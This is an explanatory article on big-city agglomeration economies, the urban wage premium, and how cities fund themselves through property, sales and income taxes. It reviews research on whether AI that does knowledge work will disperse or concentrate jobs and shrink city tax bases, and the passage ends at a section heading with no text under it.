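# Big-city economies and city budgets when AI does knowledge work

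## How large cities earn high wages and fund their services

Large cities in rich countries depend heavily on knowledge work, which includes law, finance, software, consulting, research, management and other jobs that produce information or advice. Knowledge workers usually earn more in a large city than in a small one. Their pay supports the office towers where they work, the homes they buy and the shops and restaurants near both, all of which city governments tax to pay for police, schools, streets and parks. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a growing part of this work. How that affects cities depends on why big cities pay more and how they raise public revenue from their local economies.

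Workers in large cities earn much more than workers elsewhere. *Learning by Working in Big Cities* (De la Roca and Puga, 2017) uses Spanish social security and tax records and finds that workers in Madrid earned an average of 31,000 euros a year, 21 percent more than workers in Valencia and 55 percent more than workers in the countryside. The paper also cites figures showing that American metropolitan areas of over a million people pay about 30 percent more than rural areas, and that Paris pays 60 percent more than rural France. The urban wage premium is the extra pay a worker earns in a large city compared with a similar worker in a smaller place. The raw gaps overstate this premium because the workers in the two places differ.

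Employers need a reason to pay even a modest big-city wage premium. A software company that sells to the whole country could move to a cheaper town and cut its wage bill. De la Roca and Puga argue that since many such companies stay in large cities, they must get some productive advantage that makes up for the higher wages. This advantage is called agglomeration economies, the productivity gains that come from many firms and workers being close together.

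### Sharing, matching and learning

In *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, the English economist Alfred Marshall gave the classic account of why a skilled trade stays in one town for generations. The trade may have settled there for a trivial reason. Sheffield, for example, made cutlery chiefly because the local grit made good grindstones. Once a trade had settled, specialist suppliers grew up around it, employers and skilled workers could count on finding one another, and knowledge of the trade was "as it were in the air", so children picked up much of it without noticing.

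More than a century later, Duranton and Puga (2003) sorted the theories by mechanism in *Micro-Foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies*, a handbook chapter published in 2004. They pointed out that a bigger market can help a firm find the right worker, supplier or idea, and that this is a single mechanism even though it could go under any of Marshall's headings. Most urban economists now use their categories of sharing, matching and learning.

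Sharing is the easiest to picture. An ice rink costs too much for one household, and nobody can build a thousandth of a rink, so a town has to be big enough to fill one. The same holds for airports, and for specialist suppliers such as a patent translator or a firm that audits only insurers. Duranton and Puga show how this raises productivity in a model where each supplier must cover a fixed cost before it sells anything. Suppliers in the model all end up the same size, however large the city, so twice as many workers means twice as many kinds of supplier. Producers who buy from them do better with the wider choice. With suitable units, total output is

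Y = L^(1+ε)

where L is the number of workers and ε measures how much variety is worth to the buyers. If ε were 0.05, doubling the workforce would multiply output by 2^1.05, or about 2.07, and output per worker would rise by 3.5 percent.

Matching workers to jobs is easier in a large city. A tax lawyer with an unusual speciality and the one firm that needs it are more likely to find each other there. Marshall described the opposite case, an isolated factory whose owner struggled to replace a skilled worker and whose skilled workers had nowhere else to go if they lost their jobs. *The Economics of Urban Density* (Duranton and Puga, 2020) reviews German evidence that high-paid workers and high-paying firms pair up more often in denser cities.

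Learning covers the ways people pick up skills and ideas from others nearby. Economists call it a knowledge spillover when the learner doesn't pay for it. One study in the same review tracked the smartphones of technology workers in Silicon Valley and found that when workers from different firms met by chance more often, their firms later cited each other's patents more. Learning is the mechanism that AI seems most likely to disturb, since a chatbot can also answer a junior employee's question. It is also the hardest to observe. Duranton and Puga say that economists broadly agree on how much density raises productivity but are much less sure which mechanism is responsible. In *There's Nothing in the Air*, Adenbaum, Babalievsky and Jungerman (2025) attribute nearly all the faster wage growth in large French cities to the firms, coworkers and job moves found there, and little to learning from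 the city at large.

### The city-size elasticity

The usual summary of these effects is the city-size elasticity, the percentage by which wages or output per person rise when a city's population is 1 percent larger. The wage is A × N^β, where N is population, β is the elasticity and A stands for everything else that affects pay. Doubling the population multiplies the wage by 2^β, which is about 1.035 at an elasticity of 0.05. A job that pays $80,000 in one city would then pay about $82,800 in a city twice as large. The effect compounds with each doubling. A metropolitan area of 8 million people is five doublings larger than one of 250,000, so its wages would be about 19 percent higher.

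The 0.05 in this example is close to real estimates. De la Roca and Puga estimate 0.051 for workers in Spain who have spent several years in a city. Workers gain a little under half of that when they move, and the rest builds up as pay rises faster with experience in large cities, an effect known as the wage growth premium. For the United States, Duranton and Puga (2023), in *Urban Growth and Its Aggregate Implications*, estimate 0.04 at first and 0.08 after workers have had time to learn. Another common figure, also 0.04, measures how productivity responds to density (people per square kilometre) rather than population. The two measures are not interchangeable, because density in American metropolitan areas rises only about half as fast as population.

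Educated workers gain most from working in large cities. *Location, Location, Location* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, 2023) reports elasticities of pay with respect to city size of 0.071 for Americans with exactly 16 years of schooling and 0.030 for those with 12, before adjusting for ability. So the people whose jobs AI can most readily do are, in many cases, those whose pay has benefited most from working in a big city.

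### Sorting, and why housing takes much of the gain

The unadjusted pay gap between large and small cities can partly reflect sorting, the tendency of more able workers and more productive firms to locate in large cities. If the ablest graduates of every small town moved to the capital, average pay there would rise even if they would have earned just as much elsewhere. Economists try to remove this effect by following the same people from one city to another and comparing their pay before and after the move. Card and his coauthors attribute about half of the American big-city gap to sorting, while De la Roca and Puga found little of it in Spain beyond broad differences in occupation.

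A city collects the same tax from a well-paid lawyer whether the city made her productive or she already was when she came. But if her high pay comes from working near other lawyers, a technology that makes proximity less useful could lower it. If it comes from her own ability, she would earn as much elsewhere, and the city would lose her taxes if she left.

Workers in large cities gain less from their higher pay than it suggests, because housing there is more expensive. *The Wealth of Cities* (Glaeser and Gottlieb, 2009) sets out the standard reasoning. If two cities have equal rents but one pays more for the same job, people move to the better-paid city and compete for its homes, and rents rise until the extra pay no longer makes the move worthwhile. Economists call this point a spatial equilibrium. High incomes in New York therefore do not show that New Yorkers are better off. In American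 data, Card and his coauthors find that higher housing costs offset at least all of the pay gain from working in a larger place.

This describes an average. Lawyers in the New York area spend 21 percent of their income on housing and janitors spend 52 percent, according to Works in Progress' *Agglomeration benefits are here to stay*, so the lawyers are better off than lawyers in the Deep South, but the janitors are worse off than janitors there. The reasoning also assumes that people move readily, which Glaeser and Gottlieb think is a safer assumption in America than in Europe. Nor does it show how much hardship the prices may cause. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the median house price was $1.45 million in May 2026, against a median household income of $137,100, according to Goff, who writes a running review of research on city size.

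Much of the extra pay that workers earn in large cities ends up in the price of land. In French cities, the price of land at the centre rises by about 0.30 percent for each 1 percent of extra population, several times as much as wages do, according to an estimate in Duranton and Puga's 2020 review. A city that taxes land and buildings therefore collects part of the wage premium even if it does not tax wages.

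### What cities tax

American local governments, which include counties and school districts as well as cities, levy about $886 billion a year in taxes. According to *How Local Governments Raise Revenue* (Jefferson and Hendricks, 2024), three-fourths of this comes from property taxes, 18 percent from sales and excise taxes and 6 percent from income taxes. Each depends on knowledge work in a different way. Property tax depends on the value of offices, shops and homes, and sales tax on what residents, commuters and visitors spend, including on office workers' lunches. Income and payroll taxes depend directly on wages. The National League of Cities found in its 30th annual survey of city finances that nearly all US cities levied a property tax and 55 percent taxed retail sales, but only about 15 percent had the authority to tax income or payrolls.

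The mix of taxes depends mostly on the state, because states decide which taxes their cities may levy and often cap the rates. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Local Governments Raise Their Tax Dollars* (2021) reports that property tax supplied 98 percent of local tax revenue in Connecticut and Maine, general sales tax 66 percent in Oklahoma, and income tax 45 percent in Kentucky. Boston cannot levy a general sales or income tax and gets more than 70 percent of its revenue from property tax, according to a later Pew report, *The Remote Work Challenge* (Goodman 2026). New York City taxes property and sales, but also residents' incomes and business profits, so a bad year on Wall Street quickly affects its budget. Philadelphia's wage tax also applies to commuters who live outside the city, and the city has lost a good deal of that revenue since many of them began working from home.

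Many European cities are funded differently. Dutch cities, for instance, receive most of their income as grants from the national government and raise only a small part from local property tax. Swedish cities, by contrast, live mainly on a tax on residents' incomes. If office values fell in Amsterdam, the national treasury would absorb most of the loss, and the city would suffer to the extent that parliament later cut the grants. Boston has little such protection because state aid fell from 21.5 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2006 to 10.8 percent in fiscal 2026.

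### From an assessed value to a tax bill

To calculate property taxes, a public official called an assessor estimates what each property is worth, which is its assessed value. The assessor values a house mainly by what similar houses have sold for, and an office building usually by the rent it brings in. The owner's tax bill is the assessed value, minus any exemptions, multiplied by the tax rate.

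Cities often decide how much property tax to raise before they set the rate. A city might have $10 billion of taxable property, of which $3 billion is offices and $7 billion is homes and everything else. If the council needs $200 million, it sets the rate at 2 percent, and the owner of a $500,000 house pays $10,000. If the assessed value of the offices then falls by 30 percent, the city has $9.1 billion of property to tax and needs a rate of about 2.2 percent to raise the same $200 million. The homeowner's bill rises to about $11,000 although the house has not changed, while office owners together pay $46 million instead of $60 million. If the council keeps the rate at 2 percent, the city collects $18 million less.

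A fall in office values can therefore cause a budget shortfall or raise homeowners' tax bills, depending partly on state law. Many states impose a levy limit, which caps the total property tax a city may raise or how fast that total may grow. Others cap the tax rate.

Most US cities cannot simply wait for property values to recover, because state law or their own charters require them to balance their operating budgets, which pay for salaries, fuel and supplies. They can borrow to build a bridge, but generally not to pay police officers year after year. States tightened the limits on city borrowing in the late nineteenth century, after many towns defaulted on bonds they had issued to attract railways. When revenue drops, a city therefore has to raise taxes, cut spending or draw on reserves it set aside in better years. A city whose budget balances this year may still face gaps in later years.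 New York's annual budget of $118 billion was balanced when a speaker at an event held by Penn IUR, the University of Pennsylvania's urban research institute, warned of coming gaps of $6 billion to $8 billion, about 8 to 10 percent of the city's local tax revenue.

### From lost jobs to a city budget

An AI system that drafts contracts could lead a city to close a library, but only through several steps, and the damage can shrink, stop or grow at each one.

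1. Employers have to need fewer knowledge workers, or pay them less. High AI exposure, meaning that AI could do or speed up a large share of a job's tasks, does not settle this. Cheaper legal advice may lead people to buy more of it.
2. The loss has to fall on large cities in particular, and other local employers have to fail to make it up. Marshall thought a district with one main industry liable to "extreme depression" and a large town with several much safer.
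3. Firms have to give up office space. Some will keep the floor and spread out, and many have leases with years to run.
4. Rents and sale prices have to fall, for offices and possibly for homes. Houses outlast the jobs that paid for them, so in a shrinking city prices tend to drop further than population does.
5. Assessors have to record the fall. Only about half of US states require a new assessment every year, and a new value usually affects the bill a year later.
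6. Revenue has to drop by enough to matter. If property tax supplies half of a city's revenue, and offices are a fifth of the taxable property, a 30 percent fall in their value costs 3 percent of revenue at an unchanged rate. Growth in other taxes may hide it.
7. The city has to be unable to cover the gap without harming itself. If worse services or higher taxes drive people out and property values fall again, the result is what economists have called an urban doom loop.

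Layoffs reduce wage and sales tax revenue sooner than property tax revenue, because they don't have to lower building values first. A consultant who loses her job in Philadelphia stops paying wage tax with her last pay cheque, and the café downstairs sells fewer lunches the same week. In Boston, the same layoffs might take several years to affect property assessments. Wage and sales taxes also recover faster. Pew Charitable Trusts (2025) reported that sales tax revenue in Dallas grew by 15 percent in fiscal 2022, then by 4 or 5 percent a year.

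## Theories of whether AI disperses or concentrates knowledge work

If AI reduced the need for lawyers and analysts by the same proportion everywhere, large cities would still lose a larger share of their jobs than small ones, because more of their workers do such work. They would lose even more if AI also weakened agglomeration economies, since employers would then have less reason to pay a premium for big-city workers. Some economists expect AI to weaken these economies by teaching and informing people as well as a big-city workplace does, which would let firms and workers spread out. Others expect AI to strengthen them by making the people and meetings found in a few cities more valuable, as earlier communication technology seems to have done.

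### Learning without a person at the other end

Goff makes the most direct case for dispersal. The telegraph, the telephone and the internet carried messages between people, so getting an answer still required someone who knew it and was willing to help. A chatbot can answer without such a person, so a junior accountant in a small town can ask it what her counterpart in London would ask a colleague over lunch. Goff concludes that AI can replace much of the knowledge spillover that large cities provide. He also thinks the benefits of city size were already shrinking, so AI would only have to speed up that decline.

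His main evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents working for a company that sells business software. The company gave different agents a chat assistant at different times. The assistant, built on an early language model, suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. It raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average and by 30 percent among less-skilled agents. The best agents sped up only a little, and the quality of their work slipped slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not have it.

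The agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. During software outages, they worked faster without its suggestions than they had before they first got it, and weaker agents came to write more like strong ones. This closely resembles knowledge spilling over from experts to novices. But the assistant spread good practice within one company, so it replaced learning from coworkers more than learning from people elsewhere in the city. That could still matter a great deal to cities, because Adenbaum and colleagues trace most of the big-city gain in France to firms and coworkers.

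Customer support is a weak guide to law or finance, though, because companies moved much of it to cheaper places long before AI and keep a written record of every conversation that a model can learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring, so they could not tell whether the weaker agents' gains raised their pay. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found a similar split. With AI, the weakest fifth of agents responded about 12 percent faster and the strongest fifth about 9 percent slower, and the strongest agents' customers became more likely to come back within ten minutes.

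Local learning may have been fading even before AI. Works in Progress' *Cities aren't the innovation incubators they used to be* (2020) describes research finding that economists who moved to top universities in the 1970s published more afterward, but that this effect had disappeared by the 1990s. Inventors who work close together also seem to have lost most of their advantage over inventors far apart, which the article attributes to cheaper travel and the internet. These findings make Goff's view more plausible, but they also raise a problem for it, because large cities kept paying more through those decades. Either learning from people nearby was never the main reason for the higher pay, or it continued in ways that patents and journal articles do not record.

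Patrick Adler, a geographer at the University of Hong Kong, gives a different reason to expect dispersal in HKU Bulletin's *The Challenge to 'Creative Cities'* (2026). AI reduces the number of people a project needs, and smaller teams have less need to gather in one place. Adler is unsure, because AI companies are even more concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area than technology companies were in earlier waves.

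Goff predicts that by 2035 the exponent relating GDP per person to city size will be at least 0.01 lower than in 2025. He puts most estimates of the exponent between 0.05 and 0.10, so a drop of 0.01 would remove between a tenth and a fifth of large cities' advantage. He asks economists to use the same method in both years, because the estimate depends on how they draw city boundaries and which other influences they adjust for. He accepts that he could be wrong if AI falls short of expectations, if something else supports large cities, or if AI concentrates work after all. He sets aside the possibility of a superintelligence that does all economically relevant work better than people.

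Goff's prediction is about GDP, which includes profits as well as wages. If AI replaced well-paid staff in New York and their employers kept the savings as profit, the city's GDP per person could stay high while its wage premium fell. The prediction would then fail, even though the city had lost part of its tax base.

### Why earlier forecasts of dispersal failed

Victorian writers thought railways and the telegraph would make cities obsolete. In *The Death of Distance* (1997), the British journalist Frances Cairncross argued that cheap telecommunications would let people do far more from home and make cities less important. Instead, New York, San Francisco and a few similar cities became richer and much more expensive.

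Gaspar and Glaeser (1996), in *Information Technology and the Future of Cities*, described how better telecommunications could increase face-to-face contact. In their model, people choose how many contacts to have and whether to deal with each one electronically or in person. Better telecommunications replace some meetings, but they also make more relationships worth having, and some of these lead to new meetings. For example, a consultant with 10 clients might meet 8 of them in person. If email lets her handle 20 clients and she meets half of them, she now meets 10. Some early evidence fitted this account. In 1997 the Boston Fed's *Perspective on Cities and Communications Technology* reported that email use was most common in the largest cities, even after adjusting for education.

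Gaspar and Glaeser also compared learning in person, by telephone and from a written source, and found that interactive communication works best for complicated ideas. In 1996 this favoured cities, because only another person could respond to a question. AI weakens this argument because a chatbot can also respond, ask what the learner has tried and explain again. But the part of their model about contacts still applies. If AI lets a consultant prepare twice as many proposals, she may need to meet twice as many clients.

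Cheaper communication did not help every city. Glaeser and Ponzetto (2010), in *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?*, pointed out that pay per worker was slightly higher in Detroit's county than in Manhattan in 1977, but less than 60 percent of Manhattan's by 2002. In their model of a city with both manufacturers and innovators, better communication lets managers in the city run factories elsewhere, so manufacturing leaves and the city's land values fall. But it also makes new ideas more profitable, because firms can produce the resulting goods cheaply in other places. Once the factories have gone, further improvements in communication raise land values again.

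If routine drafting and analysis now resemble manufacturing in 1970, AI could cause a similar fall and recovery in land values. The model guarantees a recovery only because it assumes that innovators learn from one another through direct contact and so stay in the city. Goff doubts this assumption. Even if he is wrong, the recovery may come too late for a city that has to balance its budget every year. The model also has a second city, specialised in manufacturing, which falls behind the more innovative one.

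### Work that may still need a city

Much expert knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot fully write it down. A good negotiator may know when to stop talking without being able to state a rule for it. Novices pick up such skills mostly by working beside experts. Adler adds that people take more risks with partners they trust, and trust people more when they expect to meet them again. Contact may also matter more for producing new ideas than for spreading existing ones. Goff himself cites a study of 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications in which Lin, Frey and Wu found that remote teams were less likely to make breakthroughs. But he notes that few people work in research, even in San Francisco.

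AI may interrupt on-the-job learning without replacing it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices learn by working with experts, and the best experts each teach several novices. In the model, automating entry-level work raises output at first but can slow growth later if it moves novices away from the best experts, even when the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. For a city, this would mean a period of high profits and well-paid senior staff, followed years later by a shortage of people able to replace them.

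Arpit Gupta, a finance professor at New York University, argues in his 2026 essay *How New York City Can Come Out a Winner in the AI Age* that AI will concentrate work in a few large cities. He expects New York to lead in applying AI to industries it already has, such as finance, law and medicine, but not to overtake San Francisco in building the most advanced models. In his view, regulation and private data protect banks and hospitals as AI models improve, while a company that only adds a simple interface to someone else's model has no such protection. An AI model can give good legal advice, for example, but it cannot offer attorney-client privilege, and AI companies cannot see a fund's record of the deals it turned down. Gupta concludes that the people who build and check these systems will work near the firms that hold the data, and that the world may have room for only a few such centres.

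Regulation and private data might help a New York bank survive without keeping its staff in New York. The bank can give an engineer in Ohio secure access to its records, and a law licence is valid throughout a state. The argument that these advantages keep jobs in the city also needs a reason for people to work in the same place, such as tacit knowledge or trust. Firms in expensive cities also have the strongest reason to automate, because staff cost more there while software costs about the same everywhere. The American Economic Association describes this mechanism in a summary of work by Eeckhout and co-authors. New York could therefore become the world centre of applied AI in finance while employing fewer people in the industry.

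Others expect AI to concentrate knowledge work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *How will AI affect cities and travel?* (2025) that cities with a speciality, such as high-frequency trading in Chicago, would keep benefiting from professionals who gather to swap ideas. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, predict larger firms and less freedom for local managers. Goldfarb explains in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that, in their view, AI lets headquarters use knowledge that once only the person on the spot had. A regional manager in a small city might then lose authority to a head office in a large one.

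Offices in the centre of a large city could also stay full while wages there stop growing. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that skilled workers and the jobs most exposed to AI remained in Beijing's core neighbourhoods while pay there stagnated. Its explanation is that AI makes difficult tasks easier for everyone, so more people compete for the same jobs and must work harder to keep their place. Because it compares only parts of one city, the paper cannot show whether Beijing is gaining or losing ground to smaller cities.

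### Who solves the problems inside a firm

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) separates knowledge workers by how much they know, while most of these arguments treat them as one group. In the model, each person can solve some share of the problems that come up at work. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt each problem first, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help with the problems workers can't solve. If workers can solve 80 percent of problems alone, and each request for help takes a solver half as long as a worker spends on a problem, one solver can support 10 workers.

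In the model, AI is a large supply of agents that all know the same amount. Autonomous AI can do a worker's job or a solver's, and its effect on pay depends on how much it knows. The table applies Ide and Talamàs' equations to a case they use as an illustration, in which knowledge is spread evenly across the population and help takes half as long as the work itself. A person who solved one problem per period without help would earn 1.

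| Share of problems the person can solve | Pay without AI | Pay when AI can solve 42.5 percent | Pay when AI can solve 85 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 50 percent | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 90 percent | 1.14 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The weaker AI competes with ordinary workers and gives experts cheap assistants, so pay rises at the top and falls at the bottom. The stronger AI can also act as a solver, which helps the least knowledgeable people, but it competes with everyone who is only somewhat better than it. A person who can solve 90 percent of problems gains 45 percent from the weaker AI and loses 10 percent from the stronger one.

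The model doesn't include cities, so any conclusion about location is an inference. If solvers work mostly in large cities and workers are more spread out, the weaker AI would widen the gap between large and small places. The stronger AI would narrow the gap for most people but benefit a small elite. A city whose tax base depends on many good but not exceptional lawyers and analysts might therefore benefit from AI for some years, then lose ground as the AI improved.

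Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only advise, like the customer-support assistant. Such AI benefits the least knowledgeable people most, because it helps them without competing for their work, but total output is lower than with autonomous AI. The evidence that AI helps novices comes largely from tools of this kind, so it is a poor basis for predicting what happens when AI does the work itself, as at Klarna, a payments company that automated over 700 customer-service jobs.

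The main version of the model assumes there is always enough work for everybody. In one extension, AI is so plentiful that there is no longer enough work, and everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. In another, AI can solve every problem, and even the most knowledgeable people lose out. Goff excludes a similar case from his forecast.

### From a smaller wage premium to a smaller tax base

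A fall of 0.01 in the elasticity of wages with respect to city population could matter for a large city's budget. At an elasticity of 0.05, wages in a city of 10 million people are 26 percent higher than in a city of 100,000 (100^0.05 = 1.26). At 0.04, they are 20 percent higher, so wages in the larger city fall by about 4.5 percent relative to the smaller one.

House prices in the larger city fall further than wages, relative to the smaller city. Suppose that workers can move freely, other goods cost the same in both cities, and housing takes a third of spending. Workers are then equally well off in both cities when wages divided by the cube root of house prices are the same. If housing costs 3 percent more, they need about 1 percent more pay to compensate. The ratio of house prices between the two cities is therefore the cube of the wage ratio. At an elasticity of 0.05, homes in the larger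 city cost 2.0 times as much as in the smaller one, and at 0.04 they cost 1.74 times as much. That is a fall of about 13 percent, almost three times the fall in relative wages. Compared with the smaller city, the larger city's wage tax base would shrink by less than 5 percent and its property tax base from homes by about 13 percent.

These are relative falls, and actual prices might drop by less or not at all. If the change took ten years, house prices in the larger city would lag those in the smaller city by about 1.4 percent a year, which ordinary inflation could hide. AI might also make the whole country richer. If wages and house prices in the smaller city rose by 10 percent, wages in the larger city would still rise by about 5 percent, while its house prices would fall by about 4 percent. Its property tax base would then shrink while its residents earned more.

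The calculation assumes a spatial equilibrium, in which poor amenities as well as high rents can offset high wages, as *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024) points out. Amenities are the things that make a place pleasant apart from pay, such as good weather, parks and theatres. If they stay the same, so does the 13 percent figure, because they affect house prices equally before and after. But amenities can change with income. A city that loses highly paid residents may also lose restaurants and cut its park budget, which would lower house prices further. If AI lets people earn a good living anywhere, however, more of them may choose a city because they enjoy it, which would support prices there.

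Some workers are less free to move because they have family nearby, own a home or belong to a profession that requires a local licence. *Gentrification, Mobility, and Consumption* (2024) uses the idea of a marginal worker, who is indifferent between two cities and whose choice determines the difference in prices between them. If most people in the larger city have strong reasons to stay, few leave when pay falls, and house prices drop by less than 13 percent. Residents then bear more of the loss through lower living standards. The city keeps more of its property tax revenue, but residents find it harder to pay.

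Housing supply matters once workers differ in this way. Where construction is easy, builders respond to weaker demand by building less, which limits the fall in prices. Where the number of homes is nearly fixed, as in a fully built-up city or one that is already shrinking, weaker demand mainly lowers prices. San Francisco has restricted construction so much that builders there have little to cut back.

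The share of spending that goes on housing also varies. In New York, it is 21 percent for lawyers and 52 percent for janitors. The same calculation gives a fall in prices of about 20 percent in neighbourhoods where lawyers set the price, and about 8 percent where janitors do. Expensive neighbourhoods provide a large part of a city's property tax, so the average may understate the loss of tax revenue.

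### How much of the premium AI could replace

A big-city advantage of 0.05 may come from sharing, matching, learning or a mix of them, and AI could affect each differently. AI may do the work of a patent translator who once needed a big city to find enough clients, but it cannot replace a shared airport. It may help small-town employers find unusual specialists, or help large-city employers sort through their larger pools of applicants. *A Spatial Knowledge Economy* (Davis and Dingel, 2019) shows that the costly exchange of ideas can by itself explain why cities exist and why educated workers gain most in large ones. If AI made that exchange free everywhere, the model would leave no reason for large cities. A theory based on shared airports and suppliers could also explain high urban wages, but it would predict much less disruption from AI.

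Kikuchi (2025), in *AI-Driven Spatial Distribution Dynamics*, expresses the disagreement about learning in one formula. How easily knowledge travels between two places is a weighted average of physical closeness and the quality of the digital connection between them:

Ω = α · d^(−φ) + (1 − α) · Q^ψ

Here d is distance, Q is the quality of the digital connection, φ and ψ set how strongly each one matters, and α is the weight on physical distance. When α is near 1, knowledge spreads mainly between neighbours, and when it is near 0, anyone with a good connection can get it. In these terms, Goff expects AI to lower α. Testing this requires data, because the formula doesn't determine the value of α.

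In De la Roca and Puga's Spanish estimates, a little over half of the 0.051 total builds up with experience. If all of that part reflects learning, AI would have to replace almost two-fifths of it to lower the total by 0.01. The fall would also take time, because workers who have already learned their trade keep what they know. It would show up first among people starting their careers and spread to the whole workforce only as older workers retired. A fall of 0.01 by 2035 would therefore need either a very large effect on new workers or some damage to sharing and matching as well.

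Goff suggests a test that economists could run with public data. Young workers usually gain most from being in a large city. If AI is replacing what they learn there, their big-city wage premium should be smaller in industries with high AI exposure. Goff knew of nobody who had tried this. The test would also need wages from before ChatGPT for comparison, because some industries paid young city workers a smaller premium long before AI. Even then, it could not show whether the premium had shrunk because junior analysts in small towns can learn just as well from a chatbot or because Manhattan firms have stopped teaching theirs.

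## What wage records show about the big-city premium

Any test of whether AI is shrinking the big-city premium needs a reliable estimate of how large the premium was before. Economists work with tax, census and social security records, which show what people earned where they worked but not what they would have earned elsewhere. Depending on how economists estimate those missing earnings, their estimates of the city's own effect range from almost nothing to more than half of the difference in pay between large cities and small towns.

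### Separating a city from the people in it

The simplest way to estimate the big-city premium is to compare the wages of workers of the same age, education and occupation in different places. But databases don't record some qualities that employers pay for, such as drive or skill at negotiating. If people with these qualities tend to sort into big cities, the comparison can overstate the city's own effect on wages.

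Following people who move avoids much of this error. But someone who leaves only because she received an unusually good offer still makes her new city look better than it is. De la Roca and Puga expect the remaining error to be small in Spain, because a good offer can prompt a move in either direction and roughly as many people move from large cities to small ones as the reverse.

Comparing brothers who work in different places removes the effect of a shared upbringing, although whatever led one of them to leave may also affect what he earns. Governments occasionally provide something closer to an experiment by deciding where people live. *The Return to Big-City Experience* (Eckert, Hejlesen and Walsh, 2022) compares the later pay of refugees whom Denmark spread across the country between 1986 and 1998. Refugees in Copenhagen started on about the same wages as those elsewhere, but their pay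 grew about 35 percent faster with each further year of work. The refugees did not choose Copenhagen, so sorting cannot easily explain the difference, though the result may not apply to lawyers and analysts.

### Pay that grows with time in the city

De la Roca and Puga found a similar pattern among 157,113 Spanish men, using monthly pay from 2004 to 2009 and job histories going back as far as 1980. When they compared men with similar jobs and education across 76 cities, the elasticity of pay with respect to city size was 0.046. It fell to 0.024 when they compared each man only with himself as he moved between cities. Economists had usually read a drop like this as evidence that abler workers sort into big cities.

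De la Roca and Puga offer another explanation. A consultant who spends eight years in Madrid and then moves home keeps most of what he learned, so his pay falls only a little when he leaves. Comparing only his pay in the two cities would therefore suggest that Madrid contributed little to it. When they let the value of a year's experience depend on where the worker gained it, the elasticity was 0.022 on arrival and 0.051 after several years.

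By these figures, a man who has spent several years in a city ten times the size of his home town earns about 12 percent more than he would have earned at home. If he moves back, he gives up about 5 percent and keeps most of the rest of the gain.

The study leaves out women because the share of Spanish women aged 25 to 54 in the labour force rose from 30 percent in 1980 to 77 percent in 2009, which makes their careers hard to compare over time. It also leaves out public employees and people in health and education. Still, *Cities and Skills*, by Glaeser and Maré, had already reported much the same for the United States. City workers earned 33 percent more than others, and a good part of the premium built up over time and stayed with people who left.

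Big-city experience raises some workers' wages more than others'. De la Roca and Puga found that more able workers gain more from it. *Black and Latinx workers reap lower rewards than White workers* (2025) found in American survey data that each year of work in a big city raised Black and Latinx workers' wages only about a quarter to a half as much as White workers'.

### How much depends on the employer

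Card and colleagues used US Census Bureau records for 2010 to 2018, which link workers to their employers, to compare pay across commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. Pay rises with a zone's population at an elasticity of 0.068. They attribute half of this to sorting, the tendency of workers who would earn more anywhere to live in larger zones, which leaves a little over 0.03 for the effect of the place itself.

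Card and colleagues also found that earlier studies of movers had understated the effect of place. An accountant who leaves a low-paying town for San Francisco tends to come from one of the town's better-paying employers and start at one of San Francisco's worse-paying ones, so her raise is smaller than the pay gap between typical employers in the two places. To correct for this, they estimated how far above or below the norm each employer pays a given worker, then averaged across the employers in a zone. Their place effect therefore includes the quality of local employers, and San Francisco's would fall if its best-paying firms left, even if nothing else about the city changed.

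Graduates' pay rises much more steeply with city size than other workers' pay does. Card and colleagues trace about two-thirds of the difference to graduates in larger cities being more skilled, and much of the rest to their working in better-paying industries. Only about a tenth comes from large cities adding more to a graduate's pay than to anyone else's. So the high pay of big-city professionals, whose work AI can increasingly do, owes more to their skills and industries than to the extra effect of cities on graduates' pay.

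French law makes it possible to separate an employer's effect on pay from its location's, because a business that moves must file a form with the local court stating its old and new addresses. Carry, Kleinman and Nimier-David (2025), in *Location Effects or Sorting?*, linked these forms to pay records for 22.7 million workers from 2002 to 2016. About 4 percent of French workplaces move each year, a quarter of them to another commuting zone. They mostly keep the same line of business, but about half of their staff do not move with them.

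Carry and colleagues split each wage into a part for the worker, a part for the employer and a part for the place. They could do this because some workers change employers within a city, which shows how much employers differ, and some employers change cities, which shows how much cities differ. Place alone accounts for only 2 to 4 percent of the variation in average pay across commuting zones, compared with about 30 percent for differences between workers and 17 percent for differences between employers. Most of the remainder arises because highly paid workers and high-paying employers cluster in the same zones.

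The elasticity of pay with respect to population density follows the same pattern. It is 0.058 before any adjustment, of which 0.031 comes from the workers, 0.021 from the employers and 0.007 from the place. Counting only the part due to place, doubling a city's density adds about half a percent to pay. Because a firm might move when it was already doing well and about to raise wages, Carry and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the moves to the province where the firm's top manager was born, which probably had more to do with family than business. The share due to place barely changed.

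The 0.007 figure measures only what a city adds to a firm that already exists, because the method treats an employer's pay level as fixed. If a consultancy that became unusually productive by developing in Paris then moved to Lyon, the method would attribute that productivity to the firm. The figure leaves out whatever cities do to create such firms, so it does not show that cities hardly matter.

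Estimates that track workers but not their employers are much higher because they count employers' effects on wages as part of the city's effect. When Carry and colleagues applied the American method to French data, place explained 27 percent of the variation, compared with 29 percent in the United States. *The Global Value of Cities*, which uses the job histories of 513 million workers in 191 countries, attributes between 45 and 73 percent of wage differences within countries to cities. It also finds that a larger share of workers in high-premium cities work at high-paying firms, so its results are compatible with the French ones.

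### A smaller premium behind a wide pay gap

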